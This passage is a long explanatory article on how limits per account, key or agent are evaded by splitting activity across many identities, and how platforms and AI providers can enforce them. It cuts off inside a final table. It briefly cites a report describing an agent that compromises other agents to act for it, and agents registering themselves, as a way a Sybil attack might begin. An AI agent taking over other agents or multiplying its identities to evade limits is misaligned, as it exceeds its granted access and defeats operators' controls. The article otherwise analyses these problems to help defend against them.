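# How limits on each agent or account are evaded with many identities, and how to enforce them

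## What a limit per identity is and how many identities defeat it

Online services limit how much each participant may do, such as how many requests a program may send in an hour, how many concert tickets a customer may buy or how many votes a member may cast. An *identity* is what a service counts as one participant, such as an account, an API key (a code sent with each request to identify the customer), a cryptocurrency wallet or a registered software agent (a program that plans and carries out tasks on someone's behalf). A *per-identity cap* is a limit on requests, purchases, spending or votes that applies to each identity separately.

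People who set a cap on each identity usually want to limit the party behind it, but one party may hold several identities. *Splitting* means dividing one party's activity among identities so that each stays under its cap. It is often part of a *Sybil attack*, in which one party presents many identities to a system that treats them as separate participants.

### What the caps are for

Many caps exist to share out something scarce. A ticket seller limits seats per buyer so that more people get seats. Computing services limit use because their capacity is scarce. OpenAI's *Rate limits* page, which explains the limits on its programming interface, gives fair access as one reason for them, since one heavy customer could slow the service for everyone else. Anthropic's *Rate limits*, the equivalent page for its Claude models, also cites fair distribution among users.

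Both companies also use limits to contain load. In addition to its per-minute limits, Anthropic has a "ramp limit", which restricts how fast an organisation's use of a model may grow. Requests in a sudden surge can therefore be refused even when the organisation is below its per-minute limits.

Caps also slow harmful activity. OpenAI's example is a malicious customer who floods the interface with requests. Caps hinder less conspicuous abuses too, such as unauthorised *distillation*, the training of one model on the outputs of another, which requires a great many outputs. They also limit the damage from accidents. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Australian government, recommends that organisations set hard limits on how fast each of their own agents may act, how much it may consume and how often it may call on outside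 tools, but acknowledges that the right thresholds are hard to determine.

In elections, ratings and reputation systems the cap is often one per participant, and its purpose is to give each participant one voice.

Splitting activity across many identities harms some of these purposes more than others. A service can protect its computers by limiting total traffic, however many accounts produce it. A party with many accounts then takes most of the available capacity, and the service turns away honest customers. *Who is the 'I' in AI?* (2026), a proposal for identifying autonomous agents, lists a version of this threat in which someone creates many agents that together use up the storage or bandwidth other users need. No similar limit on the total can protect a vote, because the number of identities directly decides the outcome.

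### Fifty keys

Suppose a service allows each key 100 requests an hour. A party with 50 keys can send 5,000 requests an hour without exceeding the limit on any key. In the service's logs, that party looks like 50 customers who each used their full allowance.

A party with *m* identities, each capped at *c* actions, can take *m* × *c* actions in total, so it sets its own limit by choosing *m*. Lowering the cap doesn't fix this. If the service halves the allowance to 50 requests per key, the party can get back to 5,000 requests by holding 100 keys, while every honest customer with a single key loses half their allowance.

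*AgentValve* (2026), a proposal for controlling payments between AI agents, reproduces the multiplication in a simulation. It places *m* false identities behind one gateway, whose connection to the honest participants can carry an amount *C*. Two comparison policies authorise *m* × *C* in total. The proposed scheme limits the amount that can pass from the honest participants to the false identities, so its exposure stays at *C* however many false identities there are.

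Giving newcomers very little weight is subject to the same arithmetic. In *Deliberative Curation* (2026), a design for knowledge bases that AI agents maintain together, every new identity starts with a minimum weight and has to earn more through contributions that others judge to be good. This limits the influence of each false identity but not their combined influence. If a newcomer's voice counts for one hundredth of an established member's, 1,000 newcomers count for as much as ten established members. *Deliberative Curation* acknowledges that enough false identities could outweigh its legitimate senior agents, and that the design therefore needs other defences besides the reputation system.

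A provider can defeat the 50 keys by counting their use together. OpenAI sets its limits for organisations and for projects within them, not for individual users. Anthropic lets a customer divide its organisation into workspaces with their own limits, but the organisation's limit applies even if the workspace limits add up to more. An organisation allowed 40,000 input tokens a minute (tokens are the fragments of text that a model processes) could set a limit of 30,000 for each of two workspaces, but together they could still use only 40,000. Fifty keys in one such organisation share its limit, so a party that wanted 50 times the limit would have to use the same trick with organisations and appear as 50 of them, which is harder.

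### Opening, splitting and borrowing

Evasion takes three forms, and they call for different defences.

A party can get around a limit per identity by opening more identities, so platforms commonly restrict who can register and how many accounts they can have. The version of GitHub's *Terms of Service* that took effect in April 2026 allows each person or legal entity one free account on the code-hosting site, plus one free "machine account" for automated tasks. It also requires that a human, not a bot, register each account. Such rules give the platform grounds to close surplus accounts, but the platform still has to find them.

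A party can also split one task among identities it already holds. A company with 20 accounts, each opened for a good reason, may spread a single large job across all of them. Checks at sign-up don't help because the company opens no new accounts for the job. The platform can detect the evasion only by adding up the accounts' activity.

The party can also use other people's identities. GitHub's terms, reproduced in ConductAtlas' *Provision record* (2026), also forbid users to share API tokens, which work much like keys, to exceed the site's rate limits. The identity's owner may be a willing friend or a victim of theft. In *identity rental*, the evader pays a real person to open or verify an account that someone else will use. A *reseller relay* sells access to an AI model by passing its customers' requests through accounts that the relay controls. Reid and colleagues describe a variant in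 which an agent compromises other agents and makes them act on its behalf. Borrowing is awkward for a defender because the identity may pass a check. The passport can be genuine and its holder a real person with no other account, even though someone else controls the account being checked.

Holding several accounts does not prove evasion. People keep separate accounts for work and private use, and firms keep them for different departments. AWS, Amazon's cloud-computing business, advises customers to use multiple accounts so that a security failure in one does not spread to the rest, teams do not interfere with each other, and each unit gets its own bill. AWS enforces its quotas separately for each account, and its guidance lists spreading quotas and request limits across accounts among the benefits, so it recommends conduct that would evade a limit elsewhere.

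Legitimate use of several accounts differs from a Sybil attack partly in whether the platform's rules allow it and partly in whether the owner discloses it. An AWS customer can place all its accounts under one organisation with a single payer, so AWS knows that they belong together and can decide how much the group may use. In a Sybil attack, one party benefits because the system mistakes its accounts for separate participants. The two can look much alike from traffic alone, so the number of accounts is poor evidence of evasion by itself.

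### Who stands behind an agent

A human user is often also the account holder, but several parties stand between a software agent's action and anyone who could answer for it. For example, an accounting firm might use an agent to collect a client's invoices from a supplier's website. The client is the *principal*, the person or organisation on whose behalf the agent acts. The firm is the *operator*, the party that configures and runs the agent. A software company developed the agent, and a cloud provider owns the computers it runs on. The firm has one account with the supplier, holds five keys under that account and runs 40 copies of the agent at once.

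If the supplier allows 100 requests an hour, the firm's real allowance depends on the link in this chain at which the supplier counts.

| Where the supplier counts | In the example | What the firm gets per hour |
|---|---|---|
| Agent | 40 running copies | 4,000 requests |
| Key | 5 keys | 500 |
| Account | 1 account | 100, and 100 more for each further account |
| Operator | The accounting firm | 100, however many accounts it opens |
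| Developer | The software company | A share of 100, with all the developer's other customers |
| Compute owner | The cloud provider | A share of 100, with everyone whose agents run there |

One party can evade a limit on the units near the top of the table by creating more of them, while a limit on the units near the bottom makes unrelated parties share an allowance. The principal does not fit neatly into this order. An accounting firm with 30 clients acts for 30 principals, and it could argue that each of them deserves an allowance.

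Everyone on the chain can also blame someone else on it. *Who is the 'I' in AI?* lists as a threat an owner who refuses responsibility for what an autonomous agent did. Under GitHub's terms, several people may direct a machine account, but the individual who set it up is responsible for its actions.

### An old problem and cheaper copies

The problem is older than AI agents. John Douceur named it in his 2002 paper *The Sybil Attack*, which is about networks of computers that cooperate without a central server. Such networks protect data by storing copies with several participants, but a participant who poses as several may end up holding all the copies. Douceur distinguished the *entity*, the actual participant, from the *identity*, which is all that other participants can perceive of it from a distance. He showed that without a central authority to vouch for identities, such attacks are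 always possible except under unrealistic assumptions. Brian Zill, his colleague at Microsoft Research, suggested the name after *Sybil*, Flora Rheta Schreiber's 1973 book about a woman diagnosed with multiple personalities. The practice was earlier called "pseudospoofing", according to *A Survey of Solutions to the Sybil Attack*.

Douceur's paper opens with a remark by the media scholar Judith Donath that some people claim one can have "as many electronic personas as one has time and energy to create". Time and energy did limit the number, because somebody had to fill in the forms, keep the passwords and make each persona behave plausibly.

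Software agents make a limit per identity easier to evade because they are cheap to copy. *Toward Web 4.0* (2026), a study of trust between AI agents and blockchains, points out that anyone can duplicate an agent's capabilities at almost no extra cost, so a single operator can launch many agents that look independent. *Deliberative Curation* likewise expects that an adversary could use a program to start thousands of them. Both papers argue from the low cost of copying, which does not show how often anyone attacks. There is some evidence of scale from Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, where security researchers could establish only about 17,000 human principals behind more than 1.5 million agents.

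Agents can also register themselves. Reid and colleagues report that agents in AI Village, a long-running experiment by the organisation Sage, have entered themselves in public directories of agents to make contact with other agents. Reid and colleagues do not present this as evasion. But an agent that can complete one registration can in principle complete many, and they give repeated self-registration as an example of how a Sybil attack might begin.

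Platforms can scan a person's face or iris to check whether the same person has come before, but they can't do this with agents. According to *Toward Web 4.0*, an agent has no biological body, and no current standard guarantees that two agents are distinct entities. A limit on agents therefore has to rest on something outside them, such as the party that runs them or money that someone has put at risk.

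### The order of the work

Whoever sets a limit should first work out whether anyone gains by splitting their activity across several identities. Under some rules a second identity gains its holder nothing, so there is little to police. Where splitting does help, the next step is to choose the *aggregation unit*, the party whose identities the platform counts together when it applies the limit. Agents that launch other agents need their own rule for this, as do accounts held in other people's names. For such accounts, financial regulators look for the *beneficial owner*, the person or firm that ultimately controls or profits from the account.

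The platform then needs some way to know who that party is. It can require an *attestation*, a checkable statement by a trusted issuer about who or what is behind an identity. One kind, *proof of personhood*, attests that a distinct human holds the credential and need not reveal who that human is. A platform that prefers not to ask for an attestation can instead require *proof of cost*, which makes a party spend or lock up money, computation or time for each identity.

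Some evaders will get through, so the platform also has to search for *linked accounts*, which are accounts it judges one party to control. It can make a *false merge*, treating different parties' accounts as one party's, or a *missed link*, treating one party's accounts as several parties'. The platform has to decide what to do to an account on evidence that may be mistaken, and how the account holder can contest the decision. Ticket and sneaker sellers, cryptocurrency projects and AI model services have all tried parts of this programme, so their experience is evidence of which parts work.

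## Work out whether splitting pays

For quotas and prices, simple arithmetic is enough to work out what someone would gain from a second identity. The gain is harder to work out for auctions, votes and reputation scores, because it depends on what the other participants do.

### A test for quotas and prices

Suppose a rule gives one identity a benefit *f*(*x*) for an amount of activity *x*. Splitting never pays if, for all amounts *x* and *y*,

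*f*(*x*) + *f*(*y*) ≤ *f*(*x* + *y*).

Splitting gains nothing if two identities together never get more than one identity would get for the same total. For prices, splitting never saves money if two separate purchases always cost at least as much as one purchase of the combined amount.

| Rule | With one identity | After splitting | Does splitting pay? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hard cap of 100 requests | A party that wants 200 gets 100 | Two identities get 200 | Yes, for anyone who wants more than the cap |
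| Linear price of $1 a unit | 200 units cost $200 | Two lots of 100 cost $200 | No |
| Rising price: $1 a unit up to 100, then $2 | 200 units cost $300 | Two lots of 100 cost $200 | Yes |
| Volume discount: $1 a unit up to 100, then 50 cents | 200 units cost $150 | Two lots of 100 cost $200 | No |
| Square-root voting: votes equal the square root of tokens held | 100 tokens give 10 votes | 100 accounts with one token each give 100 votes | Yes |

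As a quick guide, a participant gains by splitting if the benefit per unit falls as activity grows, and gains nothing if it stays level or rises. Many rules chosen for their fairness fail for this reason. A free allowance for each customer, a tariff that charges heavy users more per unit, and square-root voting (like the related formulas some cryptocurrency projects use to allocate grants) all treat large participants less generously than small ones, so a large participant does better by posing as many small ones. A linear price removes that incentive, but it also removes the preference for small users. A volume discount gives separate customers a reason to share one account.

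Whether splitting pays also depends on the penalties. In cryptocurrency "restaking", participants pledge one deposit as security for several services and lose some of it if they misbehave. A party with several identities can cheat by attacking with many of them or by keeping some out of the attack. *On Sybil-proofness in Restaking Networks* (Chitra, Penna and Schneider, 2025) proves that no rule for confiscating deposits prevents both.

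The test leaves out the cost of getting identities. Under square-root voting, someone with 100 tokens gains 90 votes by opening 99 more accounts and moving one token into each. If each account costs 50 cents, the extra votes cost 55 cents each, and splitting pays only if a vote is worth more than that.

### What one more identity is worth

An identity that evades a cap is worth whatever its holder can get out of it before the platform bans it. Let *v* be the value of one unit, such as a request, *c* the daily cap and *h* the chance each day of a ban. The identity yields *vc* a day and lasts 1/*h* days on average, so it is worth about

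*vc* / *h*.

If an identity is capped at 1,000 requests a day, each worth $0.01, and has a 10% chance of being banned each day, it yields $10 a day for an average of ten days, or $100 in total. An evader gains by adding another identity if acquiring and running it costs less than $100, including labour.

Halving the cap or doubling the ban rate to 20% reduces this to $50. Either change makes evasion unprofitable if accounts cost $60, but not if they cost $30.

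Lowering the cap takes 500 requests a day from every honest customer who was using the full allowance, but doesn't affect those who needed fewer than 500. Raising the ban rate doesn't affect honest customers if the platform does it by recognising evaders better, but if it acts on weaker suspicions, it will ban more honest customers too. A platform that wrongly bans one in 10,000 honest accounts each day loses about 3.6% of its honest accounts in a year, or about 7% if that rate doubles.

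The formula assumes that the ban rate doesn't depend on how heavily the evader uses the account, which is often false. Suppose the chance of a ban is proportional to use, so that halving the cap to 500 requests a day also halves the daily risk of a ban, from 10% to 5%. The account then earns $5 a day for an average of 20 days, which is still $100. The evader makes the same profit per account, but more slowly.

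It also assumes that the platform catches accounts one at a time. Ten separate accounts, each with a 10% daily risk, are worth $1,000. If the platform can link them, so that catching one means banning all ten, the group has only a 35% chance of surviving a given day. It lasts about a day and a half on average and is worth about $154. The nine extra accounts then add $54 to the value of the first, or $6 each. Linking accounts can therefore do far more than lowering the cap, if the links are correct.

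Finally, the formula counts only the loss of the account when someone is banned. That understates the deterrent for a person who would also lose a reputation or contacts. The formula fits software agents better. *Deliberative Curation* notes that agents, unlike human contributors, lose very little socially when an identity is banned.

### What Douceur proved

A platform would have little need for such estimates if it could tell whether two identities belonged to one party or two. Douceur examined how far computers can do this when their only information about one another comes from messages and no central authority vouches for anyone. His model favors the defenders by assuming that honest messages always arrive within a fixed time, nobody can flood the network, and nobody can break standard cryptography. A participant can test a new identity directly or rely on identities it has already accepted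 to vouch for the new one.

A direct test has to require something that one party could not do for two identities. Participants could accept only identities that reply within a short interval, or require each identity to store a large amount of unique data or solve a computational puzzle. But the weakest honest participant must still be able to pass, so an attacker with 50 times that participant's resources can pass as 50 identities.

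Everyone must also take the test at the same moment. Otherwise an attacker can solve a puzzle for one identity, then use the same computer for the next, and so on without limit. Tests of stored data are a partial exception because a participant can keep demanding excerpts of the data, but they permanently occupy most of everyone's storage.

Vouching doesn't fix this. If members accept any newcomer for whom *q* existing members vouch, attackers who control *q* accepted identities can use them to vouch for any number of others. If honest members test newcomers at different times, even a single attacker with the least possible resources can divide them into groups of *q* and present a different identity to each group. With 1,000 honest members and ten vouchers required, the attacker gets 100 identities, even though every voucher acted in good faith.

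With a central authority, participants no longer have to infer from messages alone that two identities are distinct. The authority may be explicit, like a company that issues certificates, or it may go unnoticed. Douceur pointed out that a storage network that identified computers partly by their internet addresses relied on the body that allocates those addresses, and that a proposed privacy feature would undermine this arrangement. Similarly, a service that allows one account per phone number relies on telephone companies not to hand out numbers freely.

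A large system could do without an authority only under assumptions Douceur called unrealistic: participants have nearly equal resources, all identities are tested simultaneously, and vouchers outnumber attackers. But he asked whether a system can establish that identities are distinct. His model contains no prices, profits or bans, so it does not show that evasion must be cheap. His first result can even help a defender, because if simultaneous tests work as intended, an attacker needs 50 times the minimum resources to hold 50 identities. That may be enough for a platform that only has to push the cost of an identity above *vc*/*h*.

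*A Survey of Solutions to the Sybil Attack* credits Douceur with proving resource tests ineffective, which is true only if they are meant to prevent attacks. It adds that several researchers recommend them for discouraging attacks. Discouraging attacks is not enough when a few identities can do great damage. Two identities are enough to attack a user's anonymity on Tor, a network that hides who is communicating with whom, so requiring substantial resources for each identity protects Tor's users much less than it protects a request quota.

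### Auctions in which a second name gains nothing

If a platform cannot stop one party from using several identities, it can look for a rule under which no party gains by doing so. *The effect of false-name bids in combinatorial auctions* (Yokoo, Sakurai and Matsubara, 2004) calls an auction *false-name-proof* if every bidder does best by bidding its true values under one name, whatever the others do.

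They mainly studied the Vickrey–Clarke–Groves (VCG) auction, which can sell several items at once. It gives the items to the combination of bidders with the highest total bid, and each winner pays the amount by which its presence reduces what the other bidders get. When each bidder uses only one name, nobody gains by lying about what the items are worth to them.

*Using Mechanism Design to Prevent False-Name Manipulations* (Conitzer and Yokoo, 2010) shows how a bidder can gain by using two names in an auction of two items, A and B. One bidder will pay $100 for the pair, another will pay $80 for the pair, and neither wants a single item. If both are honest, the $100 bidder wins. But suppose the $80 bidder bids $80 on A under one name and $80 on B under another. These bids total $160, so both names win. Each name pays the amount by which its bid reduces the total value the other participants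 get. Without the bid on A, the $100 bidder would win the pair, so the others would get $100 of value. With it, they get $80, the amount bid on B, so the name that wins A pays the $20 difference. The name that wins B also pays $20, so the bidder gets both items for $40 and the person who valued them more gets nothing.

A different pricing rule cannot cure this. Yokoo and colleagues proved that no false-name-proof auction of several items always gives them to the bidders who value them most. Their argument works with the same figures:

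1. Suppose two separate people each want one item and value it at $80, against the $100 bid for the pair. An efficient auction must sell to the two of them.
2. It can charge each of them only about $20. A person who valued the item at just over $20 would also have to win, and could not be made to pay more than that, so anyone facing a higher price would imitate that person.
3. One bidder with two names can submit exactly these two bids and get the pair for about $40. To make the second name useless, the auction must charge a bidder who claims $80 for each item under one name no more than $40 for both.
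4. A bidder who values the items at only $40 each can now claim $80 each, win the pair for $40 and take it from the rival who values it at $100.

The auction must therefore reward a lie or a second name, or sometimes give the items to the wrong people.

The simplest false-name-proof auction, which Conitzer and Yokoo call the Set mechanism, sells everything as one bundle to the highest bidder at the second-highest price. There is only one winner, and extra bids can only raise the price that winner pays. But if two people each want one item for $80 and a third bids $100 for both, the third wins and $60 of value is lost. More refined designs leave unwanted items for other bidders, but the possible loss remains large. *VCG Under False-name Attacks* (2019) cites a proof that, under reasonable conditions, no false-name-proof auction of *m* items can guarantee more than 2/(*m* + 1) of the greatest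 possible value, which is a fifth for nine items. Conitzer and Yokoo note that this worst case may not arise often.

A seller can keep the VCG auction if every bidder treats the items as substitutes, meaning that a higher price for one item never makes a bidder want less of another. False names then gain a bidder nothing, according to *Combinatorial Auctions with Decreasing Marginal Utilities*. Identical units meet the substitutes condition if each further unit is worth less to its buyer than the last. A seller of interchangeable computing capacity is therefore less exposed to split bids than a seller of adjacent seats, which people want together. A cap on each bidder's purchases would restore the incentive to bid under false names.

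Bidders can also abandon a name after using it. Conitzer and Yokoo describe a bidder who uses a second name to outbid rivals on another item, which lets the bidder win the first item for nothing, and then never pays for the second. The usual definition of false-name-proofness does not cover this trick, although most auctions that satisfy the definition withstand it. A seller could make the trick expensive by requiring payment, or a deposit large enough that losing it would hurt, before accepting bids.

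### Votes

Voting rules lose more when they are made false-name-proof. Majority rule is vulnerable, since one voter with three accounts beats two voters with one each. Conitzer and Yokoo report that the best false-name-proof rule for two options is to adopt an option if every vote supports it and otherwise to toss a coin. Under this rule, a voter gains nothing from a second vote because the first already prevents the other side from being unanimous. But an option with 100 supporters and one opponent wins only half the time.

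The organiser can do better if false names cost something. Under a rule that Conitzer and Yokoo describe, a tie gives each option a 50% chance, and each vote of lead adds one percentage point, so a lead of 50 makes victory certain. One more vote is never worth more than a hundredth of the value of winning, so nobody buys an identity that costs more than that. The drawback is that an option trailing by 25 votes still wins a quarter of the time, though such close results should be rare in a large electorate. High stakes are a more serious problem. If the outcome is worth $10,000 to one voter, each percentage point is worth $100, and an account would have to cost more than that to deter the voter from buying extra ones.

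Checking some of the voters restores majority rule. Suppose an option wins by 600 votes to 400. The organiser asks 401 of the 600 to prove who they are. If any don't answer, the organiser removes them and starts again with the remaining votes. If all 401 prove to be different people, the winner has more real supporters than the loser has votes, and the organiser can leave the other 599 votes unchecked. Conitzer and Yokoo show that, in general, the organiser must check at least two identities in every set that one person could profit from controlling. They assume that one person can answer for only one identity. Identity rental breaks that assumption, because a real person can answer for each rented identity.

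### Reputation scores

Cheng and Friedman (2005), in *Sybilproof reputation mechanisms*, proved that no symmetric reputation score is proof against Sybil attacks. This limits how well reputation systems, in which participants rate or endorse one another, can discount false identities without document checks. As the computer scientist Jonathan Traupman explains the term, a score is symmetric if relabeling the participants doesn't change it, which means it depends only on the pattern of ratings.

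An attacker can exploit a symmetric formula by creating a false identity for each real participant and reproducing all their endorsements among the copies. The copy of the most trusted participant then occupies the same position as the original, so the formula has to give both the same score.

Cheng and Friedman also set out conditions under which asymmetric scores are safe. Such a score measures trust from a starting point, for example by how much trust can flow to a stranger through chains of endorsements that start with people the observer knows. False identities can endorse one another freely, but trust reaches them only through endorsements from real participants. The drawbacks are that participants no longer share a single score for each identity, and that an honest newcomer gets a low score if nobody near the starting point knows them.

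Impossibility results of this kind depend on what counts as a successful attack. *Achieving Sybil-Proofness in Distributed Work Systems* proves that one such result, by Seuken and Parkes, no longer holds under stricter definitions of the attacker's benefit. *MeritRank* (Nasrulin, Ishmaev and Pouwelse, 2022) aims for a reputation system that tolerates Sybil attacks, a more modest goal than making them useless.

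*Deliberative Curation* uses an asymmetric calculation for part of each agent's voting weight, in which trust spreads outwards from a starting set, such as agents that administrators have endorsed. Those administrators act as Douceur's central authority on a small scale. If one operator runs half of the agents they endorse, the calculation will spread that operator's influence through the whole system.

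## Choose whom the limit applies to

When a party can gain by splitting its activity across identities, the platform has to choose an aggregation unit, the entity whose total activity the limit applies to. Keys and running copies of an agent are easy to count, but one party can have as many as it likes. It is harder for a party to create many groups of companies, but the platform may not know which companies belong to a group.

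### Nine places to count

| Unit | What the platform must know | How a party slips out | Whom it wrongly lumps together | Who can enforce it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent instance | Which running copy sent the request | Starts more copies | People who take turns with one agent | Whoever runs the agents |
| Key | Which key came with the request | Creates another key | Colleagues who share a key | The platform that issues the keys |
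| Account | Which account owns the key | Opens or borrows another account | A family or team with one login | The platform |
| Human user | Whether two accounts belong to one person | Uses other people's identities | One person's private use and work for an employer | The platform, with an identity checker |
| Payment card or device | Which card paid, or which device connected | Uses another card or device | Staff with a company card, users of a library computer | The platform, a card issuer or an app store |
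| Operator | Who configured the agent and runs it | Works through a second firm | All the clients of one contractor | The platform, if operators must register |
| Developer | Which product sent the request | Switches to another product | All the product's customers | The developer or its model provider |
| Corporate group | Who owns and controls each company | Conceals ownership or stays below the threshold | Subsidiaries that run independently | A platform that can check ownership records |
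| Compute owner | Whose computers the agent runs on, and who rents them | Uses several clouds or its own machines | Unrelated customers of one cloud | The cloud provider or its regulator |

The agent instance is the least stable of these units. An operator can stop a copy when it reaches its cap and start another, or replace ten slow copies with a fast one. A company can still cap each of its own agents to contain faults, because nobody there gains by evading the cap. To limit outsiders, the platform would also have to count new copies' usage against whoever launched them.

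An employee may have one account for private use and another for work. A platform that counts people gives her one allowance for both accounts, while a platform that counts customers gives her two, because her employer is a separate customer. Two allowances are reasonable if she and her employer each pay for computing capacity, but not if the limit is one vote per person.

Cards and devices are easier to recognise than people, but limiting each card or device is a poor substitute for limiting each person. If a platform allows one account per card, a firm that pays for 50 employees with a single card can open only one account, while a person with five cards can open five. A shared card is more useful as a clue that two accounts may be linked.

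What a limit can apply to also depends on who governs the agents. Reid and colleagues distinguish three settings: a single organisation governs every agent, several organisations deploy agents under agreed rules, or agents meet on the open internet with no central authority. They conclude that controls are further out of the deploying organisation's reach in each successive setting. A company can count its own running agents exactly. A marketplace can require every operator to register before joining. A public website may have only an account and a network address to go on, unless someone else vouches for the party behind them.

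### What AI providers count

OpenAI and Anthropic apply their API limits to organisations, not individual keys. OpenAI's *Troubleshooting API usage and spend limits* distinguishes the usage limit OpenAI assigns to an organisation from the spend limit the organisation sets for itself. An organisation wants its own spend limit to hold because it protects against a runaway program or a stolen key. It may want to get around the limit OpenAI assigned, so only that limit needs a defence against splitting usage across several identities.

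Customers must ask OpenAI for a second organisation, and its help index, *Account, login and billing*, suggests that projects within the existing organisation may suit most of them better. The index also mentions that OpenAI checks a phone number when an account creates its first API key, and that each number can be used for at most three accounts. The phone number is therefore a second, rougher unit to which a limit applies. Someone with ten numbers could verify 30 accounts, and at $3 per number, the check would add only $1 to the cost of each account.

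For ChatGPT subscriptions, OpenAI counts by account and lets one person have several accounts. According to OpenAI's *Using multiple ChatGPT accounts on web and mobile*, a user can own more than two accounts but stay signed in to only two at a time. A new account starts on the free plan, and each account keeps its own subscription. OpenAI doesn't allow several people to share one account, and tells anyone else who needs its products to sign up separately. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Users Report Closures of Free API, Shared Team and Pro Accounts* (2026) describes unverified reports from users who said they had lost accounts, including shared team accounts, on 7 November 2026.

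Payments through an app store follow a stricter rule. An Apple account that has paid for a subscription on one ChatGPT account stays linked to that account, and OpenAI warns that Apple may block a purchase for another, even after the first subscription has expired. Google Play can impose a similar block. OpenAI tells blocked customers to buy the second subscription on its website, so the restriction keeps store purchases attached to the right account without limiting how many subscriptions a person may have.

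Whether a second subscription is worth buying depends on the prices. OpenAI's *About ChatGPT Pro tiers* lists plans at $100, $200 and $500 a month, with the most usage in the $500 plan. Two $100 plans cost the same as one $200 plan, so a user gains by buying two if their combined allowance is larger. Users who exhaust their allowance for some tools, including the coding agent Codex, may be able to buy credits for more, so the limit on those tools works more like a price change than a hard cap. Credits don't extend usage of every model, so a user on the top plan may still want a second account.

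In *Using multiple paid accounts in Antigravity IDE*, a post on Google's forum, a developer with three paid Google AI subscriptions said he switched to the next account whenever he hit a weekly limit in Google's programming tool, and asked whether this was allowed. If Google uses the limit to make heavy users pay more, he has paid for all three allowances, but if the limit is supposed to ration scarce capacity among people, he has taken three people's shares. Customers can't tell which purpose the limit serves unless the provider publishes the unit it applies to, such as an account or a person, along with the number.

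The provider also has to decide which activity counts toward the same limit. *ChatGPT and Codex will share usage limits for paid users* (Keverenge, 2026) reports that from December 2026, ChatGPT's Plus, Pro and Business plans will have one allowance for ChatGPT, Codex and Work, a tool for office tasks. OpenAI will measure usage in tokens instead of messages, and quick "Instant" chats won't count. Separate allowances let an account get more usage by dividing its work among products. A shared allowance prevents this, but leaves heavy Codex users with less for ChatGPT.

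Large customers can set further limits on their own members. OpenAI lets administrators of its Enterprise and Edu workspaces limit each user's consumption over a month or billing cycle, with exceptions for groups and individuals. A university knows much better than OpenAI does which accounts belong to the same student, so it can better enforce a limit per person.

### Anthropic's rule on ownership

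Anthropic uses a customer's corporate group to decide whether it may have access at all. In September 2025 it barred organisations more than half owned by companies from countries where it does not offer its services, wherever those organisations operate. AppleInsider.ru's *Меня заблокировали в Claude* ("I was blocked in Claude") reports that Anthropic adopted the rule because companies from those countries, which include China and Russia, were getting access through foreign subsidiaries. Checking only a customer's country of registration would miss these subsidiaries.

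The Russian business magazine Инк. reports that an updated regional policy for Anthropic's products, in force since 12 November 2026, applies to organisations controlled by persons from unsupported countries, so registering a company abroad does not guarantee access. The policy covers the Claude chatbot, Anthropic's tools for programming and office work, its API, and access through cloud platforms and authorised partners.

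Tests of control and majority ownership can disagree about whether a limit applies to a company. Suppose a company in a barred country owns 45% of a German firm and has a contractual right to appoint most of its directors. The German firm passes a majority-ownership test but fails a control test. The ownership test is easier to apply because a platform can often check shareholdings against records, while control may depend on private contracts. Financial regulators face the same choice when they set ownership thresholds.

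Either test also shuts out some firms that pose little risk. A subsidiary that is 60% foreign-owned may have its own managers and never share its work with its parent. If a quota treats the two as one firm, the subsidiary gets a smaller allowance, which a larger quota can make up for. Under a ban the subsidiary loses all access, so a provider needs better evidence of ownership for a ban than for a quota.

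Ownership is harder to check when customers buy through cloud platforms. Инк. names Amazon, Google and Microsoft among the companies that give customers access to Claude. When a customer buys through one of them, the cloud company may hold the contract and billing records that Anthropic would need to identify the owner. The two companies then have to agree on which of them checks ownership. They also have to cooperate to enforce a quota, because a customer could otherwise use one allowance at Anthropic and another at each cloud company.

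### Counting at the cloud provider

Know-your-customer rules, common in banking, require a business to establish who its customers are before it serves them. The case for applying them to cloud computing is that every software agent runs on a computer, so somebody has to supply the machines no matter how easy the agents are to copy. If a machine is rented, the cloud provider already bills someone for it and can switch it off. The provider may also be able to tell that one customer is running accounts at 20 websites, which none of the websites could have linked from its own records.

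In January 2024 the US Department of Commerce proposed such a rule for American companies that rent out computing infrastructure. The companies would have to verify the identity of foreign customers and their beneficial owners, and make sure that foreign resellers did the same. The companies would also have to report foreign customers who trained large AI models that could assist malicious cyber activity.

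The identity checks originated in an executive order of January 2021, and the reports on AI training originated in another of October 2023. President Trump revoked the 2023 order in January 2025. The department had not yet issued a final rule, and a proposed rule imposes no duties. The proposal would have required each provider to run its own identification programme, so a customer with accounts at three clouds would still have appeared as three customers unless the providers compared their records.

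The proposal suits the training of large models better than ticket purchases or votes. Training takes a lot of computing, so a party training secretly must either make large purchases or split them among many accounts. An agent that buys tickets needs very little computing of its own, because the AI model it relies on can run on someone else's machines. AppleInsider.ru estimates that one rented server, at a few euros a month, can operate hundreds of accounts. A limit on computing power would barely affect a party using that server, although the name on the bill might help link its accounts.

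Even the customer billed for a cloud account may not be the right party to limit. A company that hosts agents may rent thousands of machines for thousands of unrelated clients, all of which appear to the cloud provider as one customer. If a website applies a single limit to everyone using that cloud, the clients use up each other's allowances. If it exempts the hosting company, someone evading the limit can hide among the company's clients. To limit each client separately, the website would have to rely on the hosting company to identify its clients and pass on at least a code that distinguishes them.

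Websites can also misread a data-centre address, because an address reveals little about the person using it. The writer at AppleInsider.ru had always reached Claude through the same Finnish address and paid with his own Uzbek card. Anthropic supports both countries, but it suspended his account over "unusual activity" and rejected his appeal. He later found that the address belonged to a data centre of Hetzner, a German hosting company, and concluded that Anthropic had associated him with the operators of fake accounts who rent such servers. He says Anthropic has published no such rule, and he doesn't say where he was, so the case doesn't establish that the suspension was a mistake.

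Counting at the cloud provider misses agents that run elsewhere. Anyone with a suitable computer can download an openly available model and run it at home. A national rule also has limited reach over foreign providers, so a customer could avoid an American check by renting from a company outside American jurisdiction. Some honest customers might do the same to avoid the paperwork.

Identity checks would intrude on privacy, because cloud providers would have to collect identity documents from many customers who had done nothing suspicious. To count one party's activity across websites, somebody would also have to combine records of who rents each machine with records of what its agents do. Checking only customers who buy large amounts of computing would reduce the intrusion and still cover most of those able to train a large model. But it would miss a party with hundreds of accounts on one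 cheap server. Identity checks by cloud providers are therefore most defensible where the harm requires a lot of computing.

### A developer with 10,000 customers

Suppose a developer sells an agent that sends requests to another company's AI model. The developer's records list 10,000 customers. 9,800 are honest small customers with one account each, who send 20 requests a day. The other 200 are all accounts of one customer who wants as many requests as possible. The model provider can cap the developer at 300,000 requests a day, the developer can cap each account at 100 a day, or they can do both.

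| Limit | What a small customer gets per day | What the customer with 200 accounts gets per day |
|---|---|---|
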